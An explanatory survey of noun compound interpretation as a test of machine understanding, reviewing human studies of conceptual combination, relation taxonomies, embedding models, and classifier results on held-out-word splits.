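# Noun compound interpretation as a test of machine understanding

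## What noun compounds are and what the task asks

A noun compound is a sequence of two or more nouns that acts as one noun, as in *olive oil*, *dog house* or *law enforcement officer*. English speakers coin compounds freely and leave out the words that would show how the nouns are related. Interpreting a compound means supplying those words. A dog house is a house for a dog, while a brick house is a house made of brick. Computational linguists have worked on getting machines to do this since at least 1980, when Timothy Finin wrote his doctoral dissertation on it. The interpretations are useful for translation and search, and the task also looks like a small, clean test of whether a machine understands what it reads.

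The linguist Pamela Downing proposed this definition in 1977. *Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set* (2019), the online edition of Preslav Nakov's 2007 Berkeley thesis, reviews several alternatives. One counts a phrase as a compound only if the main stress falls on its first word, so *blackboard* qualifies and *black board* does not. Another requires a permanent or habitual link between the nouns, which includes *desert rat* but excludes *heart attack* and *car accident*. Downing's definition is cruder but easier to apply, especially to written text, which doesn't show stress.

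In the noun compound *dog house*, *house* is the head, which names the kind of thing meant, and *dog* is the modifier, which narrows it down. English usually puts the head last, though *vitamin D* has it first, and in a few compounds, such as *sofa-bed*, neither noun modifies the other. No word in the compound expresses the relation between modifier and head. The title of Shwartz and Waterson (2018), *Olive Oil is Made of Olives, Baby Oil is Made for Babies*, illustrates this. The two compounds share a head and a word order, but *olive* names the source of the oil and *baby* names the person it is for.

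Grammar probably can't supply the relation between the nouns in a compound. *SemEval-2013 Task 4* (Hendrickx, Nakov and colleagues, 2013), the report of a contest in which several teams ran their systems on the same compounds, gives the examples *caffeine headache*, which is caused by a lack of caffeine, and *ice-cream headache*, which is caused by an excess of ice cream. The two compounds have the same grammar and even the same broad type of relation, since both modifiers name something that brings on the pain. A reader tells them apart by knowing something about caffeine and ice cream. The same goes for Downing's pair *headache pills* and *fertility pills*. Both modifiers state what the pills are for, but headache pills remove headaches and fertility pills promote fertility.

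Sometimes knowledge of the world is not enough either. A *plastic saw* may be a saw made of plastic or a saw for cutting plastic, and only the situation makes clear which is meant. In speech, stress can help. A *French teacher* teaches French if the stress is on the first word, and comes from France if both words are stressed equally. But stress varies between dialects and speakers, and *apple cake* and *apple pie* are stressed differently although the relation is the same.

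English compounds leave the hearer to infer how the nouns are related, but some other languages give a hint. Russian, for example, often marks the modifier with a case ending. "Cut" followed by "knife" in the instrumental case means a cut made with a knife, while "monument" followed by "partisans" in the dative means a monument to the partisans.

In compounds of three or more nouns, the reader must also work out which nouns go together. A *plastic water bottle* is a water bottle made of plastic, not a bottle of plastic water. Most research keeps to two nouns, where the reader only has to infer the relation between them.

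### Kinds of spoon, and things that are not fingers

Linguists call a compound endocentric if it names a kind of its head, as *soup spoon* names a kind of spoon, and exocentric if it does not, as with *paperback*. Li, Carlson and Potts (2022), in *Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds*, give the example of *ladyfinger*, which names a sweet treat rather than a lady or a finger. The difference matters for test design because the usual form of answer assumes that the compound is endocentric. Hendrickx and colleagues, for instance, required every paraphrase to be a noun phrase with the compound's own head as its head. Under that rule, a paraphrase of *ladyfinger* would have to take a form like "a finger that ...", which is wrong however it continues. A fair test therefore has to exclude such compounds or allow answers in another form.

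A second, independent distinction is between established and novel compounds. An established compound is in common use, so speakers can remember what it means. A novel compound is new, or so rare that its meaning has to be worked out. The title of *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile* (Coil and Shwartz, 2023) gives an example of each. Most English speakers already know what a chocolate bunny is, and they can easily work out that a chocolate crocodile is a piece of chocolate in the shape of a crocodile, even though few have come across one.

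There is no sharp border between established and novel compounds. Nakov's thesis puts *honeymoon*, which has nothing to do with honey or a moon, at one end of a scale and *orange peel*, which speakers could put together afresh each time, at the other, with *boy friend* and *healthcare* somewhere between. Spelling can show how established a compound has become. *Bathroom* is now one word, *game room* is still two, and *health care* is written both ways. An established compound can still be transparent, as *Sunday* is, since anyone can see the sun and the day in it. So a system that explains an established compound correctly may have memorized the meaning or worked it out, and there is no way to tell which from the compound alone.

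### Why a dictionary cannot settle the matter

If most compounds were established, a machine could interpret them by looking them up in a long enough list. Baldwin and Tanaka (2004), in *Translation by Machine of Complex Nominals*, counted two-noun compounds in English text to see how long that list would have to be. They used the written part of the British National Corpus, which has 84 million words of mixed British English, and a Reuters collection of 108 million words of news.

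| | British National Corpus | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all words that stand in a compound | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| Different compounds | 265,000 | 166,000 |
| Average occurrences of each | 4.2 | 12.7 |
| Share of different compounds that occur only once | 60.3% | 44.9% |

Each compound in the count is two words long, so the first row means that a compound appears about once every fifty words in Reuters news and about once every seventy-five words in the British National Corpus.

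The last row refers to distinct compounds, not occurrences. The counts imply that compounds found only once make up about a seventh of all compound occurrences in the British National Corpus and under 4% of those in Reuters, so most occurrences are of compounds that appear more than once. Even so, a compound found only once in the British National Corpus turns up about every 500 words, or roughly once a printed page, and no list drawn from other text is guaranteed to include it.

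Dictionaries omit many compounds, even ones that occur repeatedly. Hendrickx and colleagues report that static English dictionaries cover only 27% of compounds that occur ten times or more. The figure comes from earlier work by Tanaka and Baldwin, and Baldwin and Tanaka describe the dictionaries as bilingual Japanese-English ones. These contained about 84% of the 250 most frequent English compounds, but only 27% of a random sample of those that occurred more than ten times.

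The number does not apply directly to an ordinary English dictionary, and part of the gap is surely deliberate, because a lexicographer has little reason to include *orange peel*. Lexicographers leave such compounds out because they believe readers can work out the meaning, and a machine would need that same ability.

A bigger dictionary would not close the gap either, because any compound can become part of a longer one, without limit. *Orange juice* can be extended to *orange juice company*, then to *orange juice company homepage*. Baldwin and Tanaka concluded that a translation system has to handle new compounds as it encounters them.

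Whether a compound is new, however, depends on the reader. A compound that occurs once in an old corpus of 84 million words may be quite common in the far larger body of text used to train a present-day language model, a program that predicts missing or following words. Its rarity in the old corpus is therefore weak evidence that it is new to the model.

### Three ways to give the answer

Researchers have asked for the missing relation in three main forms, and *olive oil* can go through all of them.

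Traditionally the answer is a label from a fixed list. On the linguist Judith Levi's 1978 list, for example, *olive oil* falls under FROM, and other labels include CAUSE, USE and ABOUT. Shwartz and Waterson describe the relation in *olive oil* as "source". A label is quick to mark because it is either right or wrong, but it gives little detail about the relation. Most lists would put both *headache pills* and *fertility pills* under "purpose", without recording how their purposes differ.

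The answer may instead consist of prepositions or verbs, often several ranked by popularity. Nakov (2019), in *Paraphrasing Verbs for Noun Compound Interpretation*, describes Mark Lauer's 1995 scheme, which allows eight prepositions and turns *olive oil* into "oil from olives". Nakov preferred verbs. He asked people to complete phrases such as "oil that ... olives", for which good completions include *come from*, *be obtained from* and *be from*. For *malaria mosquito*, 23 people gave *carry*, 16 gave *spread*, 12 gave *cause* and 9 gave *transmit*. On this view, the whole weighted list is the meaning, or at least closer to it than any one verb, and a system does well if its list resembles the human one.

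In a free paraphrase, the answerer doesn't choose from a fixed list of relations but writes any phrase that makes the relation explicit, such as "oil pressed from olives". These phrases can vary in detail. For *air filter*, Hendrickx and colleagues give a sample list that starts with "filter for air" and ends with "a filter that removes impurities from the air". Neither is wrong, but someone who had never seen an air filter would learn almost nothing from the first. Some paraphrases are much more specific. One of Downing's subjects explained an *oil bowl* as the bowl that catches the engine's oil during an oil change, which is far more informative than "bowl for oil".

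This freedom makes answers harder to mark. A correct answer may share almost no words with the phrases the examiners collected, while an uninformative one may match them exactly. Some later tests instead offer a few fixed paraphrases to choose from. This makes marking trivial again, but it also shows the right answer to a system that might never have produced it.

### What a right answer could mean

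A system can label *olive oil* as "source" without using the word *olive*. Shwartz and Waterson, citing earlier work by Corina Dima, point out that a program can attach that label to every compound ending in *oil*. It would then be right about *olive oil* but wrong about *baby oil*. A free paraphrase is harder to produce this way, but another shortcut is possible. As Coil and Shwartz note, a language model's training data probably included partial or complete definitions of common compounds, and the model may be repeating one.

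Two terms from the philosophy of language help describe what these shortcuts leave out. A meaning is compositional if the meanings of its parts and the way they are combined determine it. An ability is systematic if it extends from known combinations to others with the same structure, so that anyone who can interpret *chocolate bunny* can also interpret *chocolate crocodile*.

Noun compounds don't fit the stricter of these notions well. The two readings of *plastic saw* have the same parts in the same order, so parts and order alone cannot determine the meaning. Li and colleagues report that the linguist Barbara Partee regarded compounds as essentially memorized for reasons like this, but that people in experiments largely agreed on how to read invented compounds such as *stew skillet*. Li and colleagues take the sensible middle position that compound meanings are systematic but not fully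 compositional.

Noun compound interpretation is an unusual test of machine understanding because the relation between the nouns has to come from outside the phrase. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) uses a different kind of task, in which people and language models work out who is meant by phrases like "Felicia's parent's enemy's child". The words in these phrases state every relation, and the difficulty is applying them in the right order. A compound like "olive oil" leaves little to put in order, but its relation is unstated. A system might get that relation from knowledge of olives and oil, from a similar compound, from a default reading associated with the word *oil*, or from a sentence someone else wrote about olive oil. All four can produce the same correct paraphrase, but only some count as understanding, which raises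 the question of what a correct paraphrase lets us infer about the system.

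## How people interpret a compound and how far they agree

A paraphrase of a noun compound is correct if people who know the language would accept it, so any test of machines depends on how people interpret the same compounds. Psychologists call this process conceptual combination and often study it with invented compounds, whose meanings nobody can have memorized. They mainly disagree about whether people work out the relation between the two nouns in *mountain magazine* from experience with other compounds or from knowledge of mountains and magazines.

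### The habits of a modifier

Gagné and Shoben (1997), in *Influence of Thematic Relations on the Comprehension of Modifier-Noun Combinations*, gave experience the larger role in interpretation. In their CARIN theory (competition among relations in nominals), a reader knows how often each modifier goes with each of 16 relations, and those relations compete when the modifier appears in a new compound. *Mountain* usually indicates location, so *mountain goat* should be easier to interpret than *mountain range*, where the range consists of mountains.

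To estimate these habits, Gagné and Shoben paired 91 modifiers with 91 heads, kept the 3,239 pairs out of 8,281 that made sense, and sorted them by relation. According to Maguire, Devereux and colleagues (2007), in *A Reanalysis of the CARIN Theory of Conceptual Combination*, the relation LOCATED accounted for 82% of the sensible pairs with *mountain* as modifier, and MADE OF for 1%. Gagné and Shoben introduced their measure of a relation's strength with this formula:

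strength = P / (P + P₁ + P₂ + P₃)

Here P is the share of the modifier's compounds that use the given relation, and P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the shares of its three most common rivals. For *mountain goat*, P is .82. The rivals' shares total at most .18, so the strength is at least .82. For *mountain range*, P is .01 and LOCATED is now one of the rivals, so the strength is only about .01.

In the main experiment, people decided as fast as they could whether phrases made sense. Each phrase used a relation that was common for both nouns, only for the modifier (*mountain cloud*), or only for the head. People were slower when the relation was rare for the modifier. Whether it was common for the head made no reliable difference.

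Maguire and colleagues accept that correlation but doubt the explanation. Part of their case is mathematical. The formula that Gagné and Shoben fitted to the response times replaces each share P with exp(−αP), where α is a constant they set at 36 to get the best fit:

strength = exp(−αP) / (exp(−αP) + exp(−αP₁) + exp(−αP₂) + exp(−αP₃))

Because of the minus sign, a common relation gets a low strength, and the rarest relation contributes most to the sum. Suppose the right relation has a share of .40. With rivals at .50, .10 and 0, its strength is 5.4 × 10⁻⁷, and with rivals at .30, .30 and 0, it is 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. The results are nearly the same, even though the right relation has a stronger rival only in the first case. The simpler formula doesn't do much better, since its output is almost identical to P alone. Maguire and colleagues also looked for competition directly in the response times.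 Compounds whose relation had a close rival took 1,030 milliseconds on average, and those with no rival anywhere near took 1,073. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts.

Their other objection is that the frequencies came from pairing nouns at random, which produces phrases that hardly anyone uses. Maguire and colleagues instead classified 3,501 compounds from the British National Corpus. LOCATED fell from 82% to 51% for *mountain*, because real texts often mention mountain peaks and mountain chains. For *servant*, the relation IS (a servant girl is a servant) rose from 5% to 76%. The new figures predicted response times no better than the old ones (correlations of −.33 and −.34), though they should have if readers keep track of how often they have met each relation. Maguire and colleagues suggest that the frequencies may be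 a by-product of what the nouns mean. Mountains are large and stay where they are, so they are useful for locating things.

That comparison doesn't settle the matter. The two sets of frequencies are similar, with an average correlation of .64 for modifiers, and the experiment had only 57 phrases, so a difference in how well they predict response times would be hard to detect. A correlation of about −.33 also means that the modifier frequencies account for only about 11% of the variation in response times.

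A program that labels every compound ending in *oil* as "source" relies on the head noun's usual relation, and Gagné and Shoben's readers seem to rely in a similar way on the modifier's usual relation. But when the relation is unusual, people take longer and still recognize that the phrase makes sense, while a program that relied only on the usual relation would give the wrong answer.

### Cactus fish and finger cups

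Some compounds can be read as transferring a property from the modifier to the head, rather than linking two things. A *jungle bird* lives in jungles, but a *skunk bird* may be a bird that smells bad. The psychologist Edward Wisniewski treated linking and property transfer as separate processes, and also allowed for hybrids of the two nouns' concepts. *Investigating noun-noun compound relation representations in autoregressive large language models* (Kendrick, Ormerod and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the idea behind linking: the head noun has slots, such as where the thing lives or what it is for, and the modifier fills one of them. In Gagné's theory, by contrast, people transfer a property only as a last resort, when no ordinary relation fits.

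Property readings are hard to explain with any theory in which a modifier contributes the same meaning to every compound. In an example that Maguire and colleagues cite from Estes and Glucksberg, *feather luggage* can mean light luggage, because feathers are light and the weight of luggage matters, but *feather storage* does not suggest light storage.

Stress also affects the two kinds of reading differently. Lynott and Connell (2010) had people interpret new compounds spoken with stress on the first noun, the second, or both. Equal stress on both nouns helped people produce property readings faster but had little effect on relational ones. Neither people nor machines get this cue in a written test.

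Costello and Keane (1996), in *Polysemy in Conceptual Combination*, proposed a single process in place of Wisniewski's two. A reader generates candidate meanings of any type and keeps those that satisfy three constraints. Reading *cactus fish* as "a fish with prickly spines" satisfies all three. It is diagnostic because spines set cacti apart from other plants, plausible because a fish can have spines, and informative because it adds something that *fish* alone does not convey. "A green fish" would be less diagnostic, because most plants are green, and "a fish that grows in sand" would be implausible.

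A compound can have more than one acceptable meaning. Costello and Keane give the example of *finger cup*, which may be a cup for washing fingers in, a cup shaped like a finger, or a narrow cup. They hold that most new compounds suggest several meanings. If so, two people who give different answers may have thought of the same meanings and picked different ones.

### Stew skillets and swamp squash

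People's choices among a compound's possible readings could still follow a pattern. Maguire, Maguire and Cater (2010), in *The Influence of Interactional Semantic Patterns on the Interpretation of Noun–Noun Compounds*, cite earlier research that found regularities in pairs of categories more than in individual nouns. Levin, Glass and Jurafsky (2019) proposed a pattern based on what the compound names. They distinguished artifacts, which people make for a purpose (such as a skillet), from natural kinds, which exist independently of people (such as a squash). They predicted that an artifact's modifier would usually refer to the event of making or using the thing, and a natural kind's modifier to something more essential, such as its appearance or habitat.

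They tested this in three ways, which Potts (2024) summarizes with the main figures in the teaching handout *Compounds and the limits of compositionality*. They first collected 1,651 existing names for foods, kitchen tools, jewelry and minerals. Modifiers referred to an event in 57% of the names for artifacts and in under 6% of those for natural kinds.

Next they asked 50 people to invent two-word names. A typical item described a new chickpea that comes from Istanbul, is green and goes into hummus. For natural kinds, 96% of the names mentioned origin or appearance, as *Istanbul pea* does. For artifacts, the prediction was that names would mention use, but only 51% did. The contrast between the two groups is still large.

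The third study is closest to the task researchers set machines. People read an invented compound and wrote down what they thought it referred to. Potts reprints four randomly chosen answers for *stew skillet*, and all describe a skillet for cooking or making stew. The four for *swamp squash* all describe a squash that grows in swamps. The authors then coded each answer by the type of relation it expressed.

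| Example | Head | Modifier | Answers about appearance or habitat | Answers about an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *stew skillet* | artifact | artifact | 7% | 93% |
| *stream wheel* | artifact | natural kind | 12% | 88% |
| *stew chickpea* | natural kind | artifact | 34% | 66% |
| *stream vegetable* | natural kind | natural kind | 85% | 15% |

When the head was an artifact, people nearly always thought of an event. When it was a natural kind, their interpretation depended on the modifier, and for compounds like *stew chickpea* most answers went against the prediction. This is understandable, since people cook chickpeas, and a chickpea in a stew is partly an artifact. Levin and her co-authors also found this interaction between head and modifier in their statistical analysis. The head's category is therefore a good guide to what people will say, but not enough without the modifier.

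Individual compounds also vary. In a follow-up by Potts with 80 participants, answers for *swamp thermometer* fitted the pattern, but those for *stick whisk* fitted it less well. Li and colleagues, who later gave Levin's compounds to the language model GPT-3, report that the coders of the original data excluded 141 of 798 answers to 38 compounds, or nearly 18%, for reasons such as being unintelligible or not describing a kind of thing the head noun names. The percentages in the table therefore cover only people who had arrived at a usable reading.

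### One operation or many examples

The accounts so far describe meanings in words. Another line of work describes them in numbers, which makes it possible to calculate a compound's meaning from its parts and measure the error. It uses embeddings, lists of numbers computed from the contexts in which a word occurs, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Günther and Marelli's CAOSS model (short for "compounding as abstract operations in semantic space") applies one general operation to every compound:

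ŝ = s₁W₁ + s₂W₂

s₁ and s₂ are the embeddings of the first and second parts, and ŝ is the predicted embedding of the compound. W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, estimated from known compounds, that convert each word into its meaning as a first or second part. The weights are the same for *olive oil* as for *dog house*. If the model were right, people would combine any pair of nouns in the same way.

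Shen and Baayen (2026), in *Compound Interpretation Is Based on Analogy*, replaced the general weights with local comparisons. To find what *shirt* contributes to *silk shirt*, one subtracts the embedding of *silk* from that of *silk shirt*, does the same for *cotton shirt*, *linen shirt* and the rest of the family, and averages the results. The average is the typical shift for *shirt*. With d₁ and d₂ as the average shifts for the two parts, the prediction is:

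ŝ = ((s₁ + d₁) + (s₂ + d₂)) / 2

As in Gagné and Shoben's theory, a reader relies on other compounds containing the same noun, but here both nouns matter and nobody has to name a relation.

Shen and Baayen compared the models on Mandarin Chinese, where compounds make up about 70% of the vocabulary and each character usually stands for one meaningful part of a word. They used 42,126 of the 44,731 words in a database. A prediction counted as correct if the compound's true embedding was closer to it than any other embedding. In each of 30 runs, they held out a random tenth of the words to test the models on compounds not used in training.

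| Length of word | Analogy, known words | CAOSS, known words | Analogy, held-out words | CAOSS, held-out words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two characters | 38% | 18% | 17% | 14% |
| Three characters | 94% | 71% | 47% | 53% |
| Four characters | 99% | 94% | 69% | 67% |

The analogy model has a large lead on known words, but part of that lead comes from the arithmetic. If both parts occur in only one compound, then d₁ is the compound's own embedding minus s₂, and d₂ is the same embedding minus s₁. In the formula, s₁ and s₂ cancel out, so the prediction is the compound's true embedding. Among four-character words, about 90% of parts occur in just one compound, so we can learn almost nothing about analogy from the 99%. In two-character words, the typical family has four members, including the compound being predicted.

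On the full dataset, analogy got 17% right and CAOSS 16%. When Shen and Baayen held out the rarest tenth of the words, the models were close, at 12% and 9%. This is the fairer comparison because it is nearer to what a reader faces with an unfamiliar compound. Both models did far better than chance, given tens of thousands of candidates, but neither predicts the meaning of most new two-character compounds. Some failures were unavoidable. For example, the Mandarin word for "careless" consists of the characters for "horse" and "tiger", and no way of combining those meanings would produce "careless".

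Shen and Baayen also used the models to predict how quickly people recognize compounds. The data came from 504 native speakers who decided whether strings of characters were real words, and the analysis covered 8,752 two-character compounds. Measures from the analogy model fit the data better than those from CAOSS by 24 points on AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes complexity. Removing word frequency from the analysis, however, worsened the fit by more than 4,000 points. Recognizing a word also differs from working out what a new one means. Shen and Baayen conclude only that the analogy model is a competitive alternative, which is more modest than their title. They add that understanding a new compound probably depends heavily on context, which neither model includes.

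### When the answers differ

Levin's participants gave very similar explanations, but other studies have found much less agreement. Shen and Baayen cite work by Schmidtke and colleagues (2018), in which people matched 600 English compounds to relations from a list of 16. Everyone chose the same relation for only two compounds, and the median number of relations chosen per compound was more than five.

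Both figures may exaggerate disagreement. If 20 people each chose the usual relation nine times out of ten, all 20 would agree on only about 12% of compounds. One stray choice can add a relation to the count, so a compound with six relations might still have one that nearly everyone prefers. The rate at which two people agree is easier to interpret, because it doesn't depend on how many people took part. When Maguire and Devereux compared their own classifications of a sample of corpus compounds, they agreed on 68%. They had written the study and could see the sentence each compound came from.

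Much of that disagreement was about labels. Maguire and colleagues could not decide whether *family activities* are activities that a family HAS, activities LOCATED within a family, or activities FOR families. *Storm cloud* fitted four relations, so two people could picture the same cloud and still label it differently. Other compounds, such as *water supply* and *music journalist*, fitted none of the 16 relations well.

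This largely explains why Levin's results are compatible with Schmidtke's. Levin's participants wrote explanations in their own words, which the researchers sorted into broad types, whereas Schmidtke's participants had to sort the compounds themselves using a finer set of labels. Four people who all describe a *swamp squash* as growing in swamps might well split between the labels "the squash is located in a swamp" and "the swamp has squash".

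Broad types can also hide differences. Levin's "event" type includes both what a thing is for and what it is made of, so a skillet for cooking stew and a skillet made of stew would count as the same kind of answer. Even on these broad types, agreement varies by compound. The percentages imply that two answers about the same compound would match at least 87% of the time for compounds like *stew skillet*. For compounds like *stew chickpea*, the minimum is only about 55%, close to the 50% that an even split would give.

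People do sometimes disagree about the meaning itself, as we would expect from *finger cup*. Shen and Baayen report that, in a study of English by Schäfer and Bell (2020), interpretations of a new compound varied more when readers were less certain what the head noun stood for, judging by existing compounds that end in it. Readers also found it harder to think of any interpretation for these compounds. An answer key for such a compound would record only one of several readings that people have.

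A test with one correct answer per compound therefore has a ceiling well below 100%. If Maguire's labels were the answer key, Devereux would score 68%, and so would a machine that labelled every compound the same way. A score of 90% would mean that a machine had learned which defensible labels Maguire prefers, not that it understood the compounds better. Multiple-choice tests can have the same problem if a paraphrase marked wrong is also acceptable.

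One remedy is to record the disagreement in the answer key. Kendrick and colleagues used a dataset by Devereux and Costello in which 34 people judged how well each of 18 relations suited each of 60 compounds. Each compound therefore has 18 numbers instead of one label. The numbers for *gas lamp* and *propane stove* are similar, while those for *rain drops* are different. With such a key, a grader can give credit for a second or third reading that many people accept and still mark an answer wrong when hardly anyone would give it.

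## Answering with relation labels or ranked verbs

Most answer keys for noun compounds give each compound a single label. The labels come from linguistics, and the best-known set is from Judith Levi's 1978 theory of how compounds arise. Levi held that speakers form a compound by deleting the link between the nouns in a longer phrase, so that "pie made of apples" becomes *apple pie*. In her theory, hearers can recover the link because English lets speakers delete only nine predicates. Three of the nine work in both directions, which makes twelve relations, and Nakov gives an example of each.

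| Predicate | Examples |
|---|---|
| CAUSE | *tear gas* (the gas causes tears), *drug deaths* (drugs cause the deaths) |
| HAVE | *apple cake* (the cake has apples), *lemon peel* (the lemon has peel) |
| MAKE | *silkworm* (the worm makes silk), *snowball* (snow makes up the ball) |
| USE | *steam iron* |
| BE | *soldier ant* |
| IN | *field mouse* |
| FOR | *horse doctor* |
| FROM | *olive oil* |
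| ABOUT | *price war* |

Levi derived compounds such as *dream analysis* differently, from phrases such as "analyse dreams", whose verb becomes the head noun.

### Eight prepositions

Lauer (1995), in *Designing Statistical Language Learners*, used prepositions as the labels: *of*, *for*, *in*, *at*, *on*, *from*, *with* and *about*. The practical advantage was that a program can count prepositions in ordinary text, so nobody has to label thousands of compounds first.

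Lauer's program went through an encyclopedia and noted which nouns came before each preposition and which came after it. Given a compound, it chose the preposition p with the highest value of

Pr(head | p) × Pr(modifier | p)

Here Pr(head | p) is the share of the nouns before p that are the compound's head, and Pr(modifier | p) is the share of the nouns after p that are its modifier. One version of the program counted individual words, and a second pooled the counts for all words in the same thesaurus category, so it could treat *cask* like other containers. In Lauer's illustration, the second version paraphrases *cask wine* as "wine in a cask", because *in* scores fairly well with the category of *wine* and very well with the category of *cask*.

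To test the program, Lauer drew 400 noun pairs from the encyclopedia, read each one in context and chose the preposition that paraphrased it best. Only 282 counted towards the score. Lauer removed 15 pairs that were not proper compounds, 41 like *patron goddesses*, where both nouns classify the same thing, and 62 like *hull maintenance*, where the head comes from a verb and the modifier is that verb's subject or object.

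The version that counted words chose Lauer's preposition for 40% of the 282 compounds, and the version that used thesaurus categories did so for 28%. Always answering "of" would have scored 33%, and the word-counting version's gain over that was barely statistically significant (p = .04). Lauer then let the program choose only among *of*, *for* and *in*, for which it had the most data. Its accuracy rose to 47% on the same compounds, even though it could no longer get the quarter that needed another preposition right.

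The formula treats the two nouns as independent pieces of evidence, which causes some of the errors. The program interpreted *computer catalog* as a catalog of computers, presumably because catalogs are usually *of* something and many things are *of* computers. In the encyclopedia, the phrase meant a catalog on a computer. To get this right, a program has to account for how catalogs and computers relate to each other.

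It is hard to know how far 40% or 47% falls short of the best possible score. Lauer was the only judge and did not measure how often other people would have chosen the same prepositions. The program also had to answer without the context that Lauer could see. Eleven test items repeated a compound already in the set, and for two of these the best preposition differed between occurrences.

### Forty-three relations and the last three letters

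In 2010, the available sets of labelled compounds had at most about 2,000 items. Tratz and Hovy (2010), in *A Taxonomy, Dataset, and Classifier for Automatic Noun Compound Interpretation*, labelled 17,509. They spent ten months sorting noun pairs and adjusting the categories as they went. They then gave online workers five batches of 100 compounds and revised the categories after each batch, mostly where the workers had disagreed. The final list had 43 relations, each with a defining sentence that an annotator could check against an example.

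The list has no PURPOSE category, because the workers kept confusing it with others. The tea in *tea cup*, for instance, is both what the cup contains and what it is for. Tratz and Hovy divided most of the old category among five narrower ones:

- performing an activity (*cooking pot*)
- creating or providing something (*nicotine patch*)
- obtaining something (*shrimp boat*)
- supervising something (*ethics board*)
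- opposing or mitigating something (*flak jacket*)

This would probably separate *headache pills*, which belong with the flak jacket, from *fertility pills*. A larger inventory can therefore address some of the complaints about labels.

Tratz and Hovy also trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign labels to new ones. It used synonyms, broader terms and dictionary definitions from the lexical database WordNet, along with thesaurus categories, word endings, and counts of short phrases on the web. They tested it with ten-fold cross-validation, in which the program trains on nine tenths of the data and predicts the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth has been predicted. It labelled 79.3% of the compounds correctly.

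They repeated the experiment with one kind of evidence at a time. Using only the last two and three letters of each noun, the classifier got 48.1% right, although the most common relation covers only 13% of the compounds. Word endings carry some information about meaning, since a noun ending in *-er* often names a person or a tool. But the endings also greatly narrow down which noun it is, and a program that can recognize a noun can learn which label usually goes with it.

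The classifier did much worse on 150 compounds drawn from *The New York Times*, where it agreed with Tratz and Hovy's labels only 51% of the time. They had excluded 94 other compounds from the same sample because these were already in the training data. If the classifier had got all 94 right, it would have scored about 70% on the full sample. Real newspaper text would also include compounds from the training data, so 70% may be a fair estimate of the classifier's usefulness there, but 51% is a better measure of how well it handles new compounds.

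That figure also looks better beside the human one. Ten workers labelled each of the 150 compounds, and their combined vote matched Tratz and Hovy's label 59% of the time. When Tratz and Hovy merged similar categories, reducing the list to 27, the workers' agreement with them rose from .57 to .67 on kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The classifier's agreement fell from .47 to .45. So when the workers erred, they often chose a category similar to the right one, while the classifier tended to choose a dissimilar one.

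### When the words are new

Later researchers mostly used Tratz's 2011 revision, which has 19,158 compounds and 37 relations. Dima (2016), in *On the Compositionality and Semantic Interpretation of English Noun Compounds*, tested whether a classifier would do better on these data if it first computed an embedding for the whole compound. One of Dima's two methods used the same general operation as the CAOSS model. The computed embeddings were good; for half of the test compounds, the real embedding was among the five nearest of 34,866 candidates. But they gave the classifier no real advantage over the embeddings of the two nouns alone.

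According to Shwartz and Waterson, Dima's explanation was that the classifiers had memorized typical words for each relation, like a program that labels every compound ending in *oil* as "source". Shwartz and Waterson checked this in 2018 by splitting the data in four ways. In a random split, the nouns of a test compound may also occur in training compounds. In the other three, called held-out-word splits, they kept the test modifiers, the test heads or both out of the training data.

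The scores below are F1 scores for the 37 relations. F1 combines the share of a program's labels that are right with the share of compounds that should get a label and do, and a perfect score is 1. The guessing strategy gives each compound the most common label for its head or its modifier, whichever works better, and guesses at random if the noun is new.

| Split | Training compounds | Guessing strategy | Dima's best model | Shwartz and Waterson's best model |
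|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14,369 | 0.319 | 0.725 | 0.714 |
| New modifiers | 9,783 | 0.292 | 0.607 | 0.613 |
| New heads | 9,185 | 0.222 | 0.450 | 0.510 |
| Both new | 4,730 | 0.066 | 0.334 | 0.429 |

Dima's model lost more than half of its score when both nouns were new. Shwartz and Dagan (2018), in *Paraphrase to Explicate*, found the same for a rebuilt version of Tratz and Hovy's classifier, which fell from 0.739 on a random split to 0.340 on new words. A classifier based on their own paraphrasing model fell from 0.673 to 0.370. Merging the 37 relations into 12 raised the rebuilt classifier's scores only slightly, to 0.760 and 0.391, so the fine distinctions between labels were not the main difficulty.

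Part of the drop comes from smaller training sets. Keeping the vocabularies apart meant discarding many compounds, which left the hardest condition with only a third as much training data as the easiest. The two middle rows of the table avoid this problem because their training sets are almost the same size. Compared with the random split, Dima's model scored 0.118 lower on new modifiers and 0.275 lower on new heads. The classifiers relied much more on having seen the head in training than the modifier. In contrast, the speed of Gagné and Shoben's readers depended on the modifier's usual relation and not reliably on the head's.

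Memorization in its simplest form cannot explain the high scores either. A program that guesses from one noun, using one memorized label for it, scores 0.319 on the random split, and the classifiers scored more than twice that. They must have used both nouns, or similarities between nouns, or both. They kept some of this ability when the words were new, where they still beat random guessing, which scored 0.066. The embeddings still represented *pear* as similar to *apple*, so *apple cake* could help the classifiers label *pear tart*.

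Shwartz and Waterson's model lost less because it had another source of evidence. It collected the phrases that connect the two nouns in a large body of text and learned which phrases go with which relation. "Made of" suggests a material, as in *steel pipe*, and "held" suggests a time, as in *afternoon meeting*. Such phrases can be informative even if neither noun was in the training data. They help less with *bullet train*, because writers seldom explain that a train is as fast as a bullet.

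Some of the errors also came from the answer key. Shwartz and Waterson looked up the ten nearest neighbours of each test compound that had its own embedding, and only about 28% of the compounds had neighbours that mostly shared their label. Often the neighbours seemed suitable but the labels looked inconsistent. *Majority party* had the label for two nouns that name the same thing, but *minority party* had the label for a whole and its part. *Enforcement director* and *enforcement chief* also had different labels. A program that sensibly gave one compound the other's label would be marked wrong.

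### Plate length

Even a consistent answer key would leave out much of what people understand by a compound, such as the difference between *headache pills* and *fertility pills*. Downing used that pair to make this objection, and also argued that no list of relations could be complete. Her example was *plate length*, which means "what your hair is when it drags in your food". The meaning is easy to understand once explained, but it fits none of the usual relations.

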